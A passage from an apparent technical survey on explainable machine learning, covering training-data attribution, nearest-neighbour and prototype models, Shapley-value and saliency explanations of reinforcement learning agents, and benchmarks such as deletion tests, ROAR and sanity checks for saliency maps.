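4. Repeat for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and reduce the others slightly, because most predictions depend on few examples.

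Before averaging and shrinking, the score of example $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\, (1 - p_i).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the new state and the example, $\Phi$ contains the shortened gradients of all the examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives the example's correct class. An example gets a high score if its gradient is similar to the new state's and $p_i$ is low. Park and colleagues note that the formula is also an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix, which means much of TRAK's advantage comes from how it shortens and averages the gradients.

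Across image and text classifiers, TRAK performed as well as the method that trains thousands of networks, and it used over 100 times less computation. Embedding similarity, TracIn and ordinary influence functions often gave plausible-looking examples, but they did not accurately predict the effects of changing the training data on these networks. Averaging over networks matters partly because of the randomness that also affected the neighbour-removal experiment. If two networks disagree only because they started from different weights, no training example can explain the difference.

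| Method | Main work | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | One pass through the network per example | Similarity to the state |
| Influence functions | One gradient per example, plus an approximate Hessian calculation for each test state | A small change in the example's weight, near the trained network |
| TracInCP | One gradient per example and checkpoint | The fall in loss when training used the example |
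| Representer points | Refitting the last layer, then one pass per example | A share of the last layer's output |
| TRAK | Training several networks, with one shortened gradient per example for each | The effect of including the example in training |

### Is a neural network a kernel machine?

These formulas all compare the state with training examples, and a neural network may itself be a kind of nearest-neighbour model. Domingos argued in 2020 that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a *kernel machine*. Like the Gaussian SVM described earlier, a kernel machine adds up an input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a weight.

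The argument follows from treating training as a smooth movement of the weights. Let $f_t(x)$ be the output at time $t$, and let $\ell_i'$ be the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to its output. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $-\sum_i \ell_i' \nabla f_t(x_i)$. By the chain rule, the output for a new state changes at the rate $-\sum_i \ell_i' \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \nabla f_t(x_i)$. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

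$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\, \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \nabla f_t(x_i)\, dt.$$

The final output is the untrained network's output plus one term per training example. Each term depends on the similarity between two gradients. Domingos sums this similarity over training and calls the result the "path kernel".

But the result differs from an ordinary kernel machine such as an SVM, which has one fixed weight for each stored example, whatever the new state is. Here, $\ell_i'$ changes during training along with the similarity. To write the integral as a weight times a total similarity, we have to average $\ell_i'$ in a way that depends on the new state, so every state gets its own set of weights, as Domingos acknowledged. The equation is also exact only for infinitely small steps. In 2023, Bell and colleagues derived a version that is exact for ordinary steps. It averages the new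 state's gradient along each step but takes the training example's gradient at the start, so its similarity measure is no longer symmetric between the two.

The terms also don't show what would happen without an example. If we train the {0, 0, 3} model from $\theta = 0$ until $T = 10$, the 3 contributes 7 and each 0 contributes −3, for a prediction of 1. By $T = 100$, the 3's contribution is 67 and each 0's is −33, but the prediction is still 1. Yet training without the 3 would lower the prediction only from 1 to 0. The equation correctly describes how the examples pushed the prediction up and down during training, but most of those changes cancelled out.

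The trained network computes $f_T(x)$ from its weights alone, without consulting stored examples. Recovering the sum over training examples requires the gradients for every example throughout training, and these gradients are no easier to interpret than the network.

### Large language models and plain search

Storing gradients is a major obstacle for large models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes LoRIF, a method that stores each layer's shortened gradient as the product of two short lists. In one version, this takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. For a billion documents and 100 layers, at four bytes per number, it would reduce storage from about 410 terabytes to 26. The paper reports that LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights.

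It is less clear whether the results justify this much computation. A common alternative that needs less computation is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and that simple similarity has matched influence functions for classifying text.

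Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the benchmark. If the task is to find the training text that taught a model a fact, the right text usually contains the same names as the question, so word search has an advantage. *DATE-LM* (2025) removes this advantage by consistently corrupting the answers in the training data. The attribution methods then outperformed BM25 and embedding similarity at finding the responsible texts, although the simpler methods had often done better in earlier versions of the task.

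The training texts that most affect a model's answer do not always state the fact in question. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found this mismatch, though it was smaller in larger models. Someone who wants to verify an answer needs a text that states it, so search may work better than estimating influence. Influence estimates are still needed to decide which data to remove, even if the texts they identify look unrelated to the answer.

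Some methods use nearest neighbours to choose candidates and compute influence only for those. Zhu and Cangelosi say that one such method, FastIF, is much faster and loses little accuracy. But these methods can find only influential examples that also resemble the state, so they might have missed the dog images that helped a network recognise a fish. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) likewise warns that attribution by one kind of method may give an incomplete picture.

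Checking such explanations by retraining the model still takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and its retraining check took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### Networks that decide by comparison

Another solution is to change the model so that it predicts by comparing the input with training examples. Papernot and McDaniel proposed one such method, *deep k-nearest neighbours*, in 2018. After ordinary training, the method stores each training example's embedding at every layer, along with the network's prediction for that example. For a new input, it finds the nearest examples at each layer and predicts from their labels. The share of neighbours with the predicted class is the prediction's *conformity*, a measure of how well the training data support it.

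*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied the method to text. In ten comparisons, covering two kinds of network and five classification tasks, the method's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the original network's. Here the neighbours determine the output, but there are many of them. Wallace and colleagues used 75 per layer, so a prediction from a five-layer network can depend on up to 375 examples. Showing a user only the closest three would leave out almost all of the votes.

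They instead used occlusion, scoring each word by how much removing it lowered the conformity. On film-review sentences averaging about 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words, compared with 5.8 when they measured the fall in the network's confidence. The shorter explanations often looked more sensible, but occlusion still handled repetition poorly, and in some repetitive reviews no word got a high score. These scores explain the neighbour-based model, which can make the same prediction as the original network for different reasons.

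*Prototype networks* reduce the number of comparisons. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) traces the approach to ProtoPNet, which learns typical image parts, or prototypes, during training. ProtoPNet measures how closely patches of a new image match each prototype, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these similarities. Suppose a bird's image matches a red-beak prototype with similarity 0.9 and a striped-wing prototype with similarity 0.2, and the weights for a species are 2 and 1. The species' score is then $2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2.0$, and 1.8 of it comes from the beak.

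However, the names "red beak" and "striped wing" are a person's guesses at what the prototypes represent. A prototype is a list of numbers in embedding space, and the user sees an image patch that stands for it. The patch doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, its shape or the leaves in the background. Prototype networks also need a special design and training from scratch. ProDG avoids this by explaining an existing classifier with pictures from an image generator, chosen to activate one internal feature strongly. It doesn't need access to the training data, but its pictures aren't training examples, so they can't show which examples the network learned from.

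Some language models retrieve neighbours as they write. One design, kNN-LM, stores the embedding of each stretch of training text together with the token that came next. To predict a token $y$ after text $x$, it combines the neighbours' next tokens, giving closer neighbours more weight, with the network's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

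Suppose $\lambda = 0.25$, and the neighbours give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 while the network gives it 0.3. The combined probability is $0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425$, so the retrieved texts supply a little under half of it. This split is exact, and the user can see which texts supplied the 0.2, but the other 0.225 is as hard to explain as any network's output. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that adding k-NN retrieval helped language models generalise when the training texts contained irrelevant details.

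Other designs, such as RETRO, pass the retrieved texts through the network as additional input. Users can measure a text's effect by deleting it and running the model again, but the texts no longer contribute separate shares of the output.

When a design compares embeddings, the examples explain the output only if we take the embedding as given, and the embedding is as hard to explain as any other learned distance. The embedding also limits the effect of deleting an example. A developer can remove an example from the store of a deep k-NN model, which removes its vote without retraining. But if the network was trained on that example, its effect on the weights remains, and the weights determine which of the other examples count as neighbours.

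## Explaining agents that predict values and choose actions

An agent uses its predictions to choose actions, and each action helps determine the next state. A feature that changes an action may change everything that follows, or it may not affect the result at all. An explanation of an agent therefore has to specify whether it concerns the action, its consequences or a prediction of those consequences.

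### Policies, returns and values

An agent's *policy* $\pi(s, a)$ gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with less weight on later ones:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards which actions lead to high returns. The *value function* $v(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The function $Q(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Many agents estimate $Q$ and choose the action with the highest estimate.

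Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. They imagine a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right, but both roads to the destination are equally long. The arrow explains why the car turns right but does not affect the length of the journey. The sign also gives the distance to the destination, which helps an observer predict the rest of the journey even if the car ignores that distance.

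### Estimating values from remembered states

*Model-free episodic control*, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates $Q$ with k-NN. For each action, the agent stores the states in which it took that action and the returns that followed. In a new state, it averages the returns of the $k$ nearest stored states for each action and chooses the action with the highest average. A user can trace these estimates as easily as any other k-NN prediction, but needs at least two lists of neighbours, one for each action, to learn why the agent went left instead of right.

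Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one and compared states by learned embeddings. Their agent plays Atari video games, and a network turns the screen into an embedding $h$. For each action, the agent finds the 50 stored embeddings $h_i$ nearest to $h$, with stored values $v_i$, and computes

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h, h_i)}{\sum_j K(h, h_j)}, \qquad K(h, h_i) = \frac{1}{\|h - h_i\|^2 + 0.001}.$$

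Suppose an action had only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, with values 10 and 5. Their weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate would be 9, and the nearer neighbour would contribute 8 of that.

Pritzel and colleagues chose this weighting so that no single memory would dominate when all the neighbours are far away. With squared distances of 20 and 25, the nearer neighbour gets 1.25 times the weight of the other, whereas weights of $\exp(-\|h-h_i\|^2)$ would give it about 148 times as much. This weighting therefore spreads the explanation over many memories. If the other 49 neighbours are at most 15% farther away than the nearest, the nearest has at most 2.6% of the weight, so showing it alone would explain almost nothing.

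Each stored value starts as the rewards from 100 steps of play plus $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ times the agent's own estimate of the rewards after that. Training then adjusts both the values and the stored embeddings. A user who reads a memory as "in this situation, going left led to a return of 10" may therefore be wrong. The memory holds embeddings rather than screens, so a designer who wants to show people the remembered situations has to save the screens separately.

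For comparison, Pritzel and colleagues ran a version of the 2016 method that measured approximate distances between pixels. People can understand such a distance, but it can't give extra weight to the few pixels that often determine an action's value. Scores were scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. After 10 million frames, the median score across 57 games was 54.6% for the new agent, 45.4% for the pixel-distance version and 15.7% for DQN, a standard neural network agent. After 40 million frames, the new agent scored 83.3%, the pixel-distance version 61.9% and DQN 52.7%, although an improved version of DQN reached 89.0%.

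The learned embedding probably contributed to the gain, but the two memory-based agents also differed in how they stored and weighted values. Like other learned distances, the embedding doesn't show why the agent chose those neighbours. A user who sees the memories behind an estimate can't tell whether the network matched the player's position, an enemy or the score display.

### Supporting a decision with past cases

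In medicine, an agent often has to learn from existing records because it can't try out treatments on patients. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller for this setting that bases each decision on recorded cases. For example, a cancer treatment should be supported by records of earlier patients with similar conditions who did well on it.

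The controller works as follows.

1. Train a network to predict the outcome from the current observation, the history and a candidate action. The layer before the output gives an embedding $b$.
2. For each candidate action, find recorded cases whose embeddings surround $b$ as tightly as possible, and write $b$ as their weighted average, $b = \sum_c w_c b_c$. The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.
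3. Estimate the action's outcome as the same weighted average of the recorded outcomes, $\sum_c w_c v_c$.
4. Discard any action whose embedding is too far from every such average, and choose the remaining action with the best estimate.

The third step relies on the network's last layer being linear, because a linear layer turns a weighted average of embeddings into the same weighted average of outputs. Suppose three past patients have the embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with outcomes of 2, 6 and 10. A treatment with the embedding (1, 2) is a mixture of the three with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so its estimated outcome is 7. A treatment at (5, 5) lies outside the triangle formed by the three embeddings. The closest mixture is (2, 2), at a distance of about 4.2, and the controller rejects the treatment if this distance exceeds its limit. A doctor could then see that the records contain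 no adequate precedent for the treatment, which a list of nearest neighbours would not show.

The estimated outcome can differ from the network's prediction, because the network fits the recorded outcomes only approximately. The cases still explain the decision faithfully, since the controller uses their weighted outcomes to choose. They may be less convincing to a doctor, because no single case has to resemble the patient closely as long as the mixture does, and an embedding of 64 numbers can require 65 cases.

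Sun and colleagues report high performance on five simulated control tasks and one healthcare dataset. However, their definition of accountability requires only that a decision have a supporting basis. A controller could meet this definition with cases that a doctor would consider irrelevant, because the network determines which cases count as similar to the patient's.

### Scoring features for behaviour, outcome and prediction

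Most neural network policies have no stored cases to show, so explanations usually score the features of the current state. Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values, which require a number $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of known features, and define three versions of $v(S)$.

- For behaviour, $v(S)$ is the probability of the action if the agent knows only the features in $S$.
- For outcomes, it is the return the agent would obtain if it knew only those features whenever it was in this state, and all the features everywhere else.
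- For predictions, it is the best estimate of the return by someone who knows only those features.

Averaging the agent's policy over the states it visits that match the known features shows how it would act with the other features hidden. This is the conditional replacement described earlier for SHAP.

In the road-sign example, the first sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the second reads "left, 2 miles". Every turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, so the returns from the two signs are 8 and 9. The car visits both signs equally often. If both features were unknown, it would turn left or right with equal probability. At the first sign this would make no difference. At the second, a right turn would take the car off the map and end the journey with a return of −1, so guessing would give an average return of $(9 - 1)/2 = 4$.

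| Quantity explained | Sign | Neither feature known | Either or both known | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen turn | First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the chosen turn | Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Return obtained | First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Return obtained | Second | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Return predicted | First | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Return predicted | Second | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

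At the first sign, both features make a right turn more likely, contribute nothing to the return, and lower the prediction. A single importance score for the arrow could convey at most one of these three facts.

Earlier researchers often applied SHAP to an agent's value function and treated the result as an explanation of the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a small grid where the best move is always north to show how this can mislead. Knowing the row never changes the agent's move or its return. Yet the row feature scores −0.5 in the row farther from the goal, because the return from there is 8 and the average is 8.5.

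The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is always zero and every square gets a prediction score of zero, even when the agent must block a winning move. The outcome scores correctly give the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because without them the agent might not block.

As with SHAP, conditional replacement can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. The arrow and the distance get equal behaviour scores because either one identifies the sign, even if the car doesn't use the distance. Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional replacement, because independent replacement would test the policy on signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles".

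Averaging the scores over the states the agent visits does not give a useful summary either. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is always zero for behaviour and prediction, so it cannot distinguish a feature that determines every decision from one that determines none. In the example, the arrow's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second.

They also warn against reading causes into the scores, and give an example from their 2023 paper. They had accidentally swapped the scores of two features and published an interpretation of the swapped scores. They now say that the interpretation considered only some of the feature combinations.

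### Estimating the scores in larger games

The exact calculation averages over the states for every subset of features. A version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 36 features has at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, so one explanation would require about $2 \times 10^{22}$ terms.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate Shapley values. To explain behaviour, they hide random features and train one network to reproduce the policy's output from the rest. Many states look identical when features are hidden, so minimising the squared error makes the network return the policy's average output over those states, which is $v(S)$. They use these estimates to train a second network to predict every feature's Shapley value. An explanation then takes a single pass through the second network.

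In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That allows typical errors of up to 0.1, which would be large compared with the behaviour scores of 0.25 in the road-sign example. Beechey and Şimşek then measured how much training the two networks needed in larger versions.

| Features | States, at least | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
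|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $4.3 \times 10^7$ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The amount of training hardly changed even though the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. In separate tests on small grids, the amount of training increased with the number of states, but adding features without adding states had little effect. A trained Mastermind agent may visit only a small share of the possible states, which could explain the difference.

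Nobody can check the accuracy of the explanations for the large Mastermind games against exact values. The second network's training error measures only how well its scores match the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek avoided the first network by using the policy's output for one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. In the 8-feature game, this halved the training time and gave the same accuracy as using exact values of $v(S)$. But if a state had thousands of pixels, an agent's records would rarely contain another state that matches half of them.

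Explanations can also become outdated while an agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two explanation updates for each agent update, the errors rose sharply as the agent's play improved. With 10 or 50, the errors stayed fairly low, so keeping an explanation current can take more updates than training the agent.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

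For agents that play games from screen images, researchers often use *saliency maps*, which colour each part of the screen by its attribution score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. All 46 claims equated the highlighted areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

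Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict, specifying the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the resulting behaviour. They tested three such claims, using maps based on gradients, on blurring parts of the screen and on hiding whole objects. They ran the tests with ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers change the game itself. Moving an enemy in the game produces a normal screen, whereas blurring its pixels may produce a screen the agent could never encounter.

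Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they moved the bricks sideways, and the tunnel with them. The highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not evidence of a general ability to recognise tunnels.

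The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to follow a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues replaced the display with a fixed number, random numbers, a falling number or occasional zeros. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the highlighting of the score over time stayed almost the same. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

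The maps correctly showed that the score could affect the agent, but their brightness did not indicate how much a particular change would matter. The fall in rewards also doesn't prove that the agent had memorised a route, because a falling score never occurs in normal play and the agent may have reacted badly to an unfamiliar screen.

In the last test, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant correlation of −0.275 between its distance and its brightness. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations for all five were between −0.063 and 0.039. Someone who only watched the game could easily have concluded, wrongly, that an enemy's distance affected its brightness.

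Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation. A map can suggest that the game score is worth testing, but the test has to establish what effect the score has. The results come from two games and one kind of agent, so they don't show how often claims based on saliency maps fail elsewhere. The Breakout test also assumes that an agent that aims at tunnels would aim at them anywhere on the screen, but an agent could have learned to do this on only one side. The maps may still have been faithful to the network. The errors arose when people translated saliency scores for pixels into claims about tunnels and enemies.

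### Comparing states with prototypes

Another approach is to explain an action by a typical situation in which the agent takes it. Kenny and colleagues introduced Prototype-Wrapper Networks in 2023 to do this for agents that are already trained. The wrapper keeps the part of the policy that computes the state's embedding, but chooses the action by comparing that embedding with those of prototype states selected by a person. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports that the wrapped agents perform as well as the originals. A version that learned its own prototypes along with the task performed noticeably worse.

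Selecting prototypes by hand takes expert time, and two experts may choose different ones. Vamshi and Yang therefore automate the selection before training the wrapper. They run the agent, record its embeddings and actions, and sort the actions into classes. A small network then learns a new embedding $g$ in which states with the same class of action lie close together and other states lie farther apart.

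This objective alone could distort the data, so a second one preserves its local shape. The method divides the states into small groups that fit almost exactly on flat surfaces, and gives each pair of states a similarity $s_{ij}$ that is high if they lie near each other on the same surface. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \big(\delta(1 - s_{ij}) - \|g_i - g_j\|\big)^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the largest distance. The network also learns a central point for each class of action. The recorded state nearest to that point becomes the prototype, so users see a real situation and not an invented average.

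In preliminary experiments on standard simulated tasks, Vamshi and Yang report that their automatic prototypes worked as well as hand-picked ones and that the agents remained competitive with the originals. This supports using prototypes to choose actions, but it doesn't show that they explain those actions well. The method selects only one prototype for each class of action. A driving agent may steer left because of a bend or an obstacle, and one picture can't represent both reasons. For continuous actions such as steering, the prototype also can't explain why the agent turned the wheel by 10 degrees instead of 15 if both angles belong to the same class.

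### Tracing a robot's success to its demonstrations

Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by maximising rewards. Influence functions can estimate how one demonstration affects the robot's loss, but a lower loss on individual actions doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each demonstration's effect on the average return, counting a successful run as 1 and a failed one as −1.

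The average return $J$ depends on how the robot's surroundings respond, which nobody can differentiate directly. A standard device from reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The probability of a run $\tau$ is a product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and the probabilities of the states that follow them. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy's weights, so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \nabla \log \pi(s,a)\Big].$$

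Agia and colleagues put this gradient into the influence formula in place of the gradient of a test loss. For each run, they estimate how much the demonstration increased the log-probabilities of the robot's actions. They multiply this estimate by the run's return and average over the runs, with a constant factor for the runs' length. They use TRAK's shortened gradients to make the calculation practical for large policies.

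Suppose a robot succeeds in one run and fails in another. Demonstration A raised the total log-probability of the robot's actions by 2 in the successful run and by 0.5 in the failed one, so its score is $(2 - 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. Demonstration B raised it by 1 in the successful run and by 3 in the failed one, so its score is $(1 - 3)/2 = -1$. The robot would probably do better without B, even if B shows a person completing the task.

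Agia and colleagues used the scores to remove harmful demonstrations and choose useful new ones. They report that policies trained on less than 33% of the data could match the best existing results on RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot tasks. They found similar gains on physical robots, and the scores also helped identify demonstrations that taught the robot to rely on misleading cues.

These results are good evidence that the scores can improve a dataset. They are weaker evidence about why a robot took a particular action, because every action in a successful run gets the same credit, even if it made no difference. The influence on a single action's log-probability explains the action more directly, but it doesn't show whether the action helped. To find out, an engineer would have to change the action and let the robot continue from the same state.

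## Testing explanations against the model

A neural network has no list of correct feature scores to check an attribution against. Researchers instead change the input, the network or the training data and check whether the effect matches the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, points out that without correct scores, most tests show only how a method compares with other methods. The result of that comparison can also depend on the test.

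### Deletion and insertion curves

To turn a deletion test into a single number, write $x^{(i)}$ for the state after removing the $i$ highest-scoring features. The result is the average output along the way,

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{i=0}^{d} f(x^{(i)}),$$

and lower is better. The *insertion test* works in the other direction. It starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

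Both tests use only the order of the scores, so attributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) always get the same result. Sometimes even the order makes no difference. In the lender's minimum function at (1, 3), removing either feature takes the output to 0, so the deletion curve is 1, 0, 0 in either order and the insertion curve is 0, 0, 1. Both tests therefore give the same result for the (1, 0) of Integrated Gradients, the (0.5, 0.5) of Shapley values, and (0, 1).

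### The replacement value can decide the winner

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks feature 1 first, while gradient × input is (3, 5), which ranks feature 2 first. The deletion scores depend on what replaces a removed feature.

| Removed features | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Become 0 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
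| Fall by 1 | 5.67 | 6.33 |

Gradient × input scores better than the other attribution on the first test and worse on the second, although neither the model nor the attributions change. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for all linear models. When the test replaces removed features with zeros, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible deletion score. When it adds random noise to those features instead, the average change in output depends only on the weights, so the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input.

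They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the removed pixels with noise, a single value, shuffled pixels or a partly filtered version of the image. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose one to favour a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to a flaw. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is far off-distribution, and the highest scores go to methods that restore a normal-looking image in the fewest steps. They measured how unfamiliar an image was by the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embedding. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score came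 from images that were not.

They found no replacement that removed information well without producing unfamiliar images. With most replacements, the network confidently recognised some class even in an image made entirely of replacement values. Values that fit the remaining features, like those in Bley and colleagues' tests of LRP-KNN, keep the inputs more realistic but can restore the information the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues propose an artificial image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero. They report a better compromise, but this replacement has to be computed separately for each network.

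### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network.

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
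3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour.

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on images altered in this way.

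They tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, 2,700 in all. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

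ROAR has the same weakness as any test that retrains: it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises cars by their wheels alone, and an attribution correctly highlights the wheels. After retraining on images without wheels, the new network can use the windows instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the redundancy of features, but argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too.

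The retrained network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, an additional cue that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an attribution highlights a bird's outline, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can recognise. This could explain how a method can do worse than random, because random gaps don't provide this cue.

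### Better ROAR scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a fall in accuracy isn't strong evidence either. Suppose an input has two features, each set by a separate coin toss, and the label equals feature 1. Some networks rely on feature 1 and others on feature 2, and an attribution method correctly identifies which. A rule that always picks feature 1, without examining any network, would still get the best possible ROAR score, because removing feature 1 from every input leaves the retrained network no better than chance.

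Song and colleagues then looked for the same problem in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They compared two ways of removing pixels at random, neither of which used the network.

| Pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A missing pixel is usually similar to its neighbours, so scattered gaps destroy little information, while removing a rectangle may hide the whole bird. ROAR therefore favours attributions whose high scores form solid patches. Blurring an attribution produces such patches but can't add information about the network. A Gaussian blur still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version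 of the test meant to fix some of ROAR's problems. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps raised their score to match the two best methods.

This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Part of their advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

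### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a weaker requirement, that an attribution explaining a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the attributions before and after. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

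Gradients passed both checks, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the gradient at a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. If it did, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When the signs were ignored, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the network computes. An engineer checking such maps by eye might approve those of a network that had learned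 nothing.

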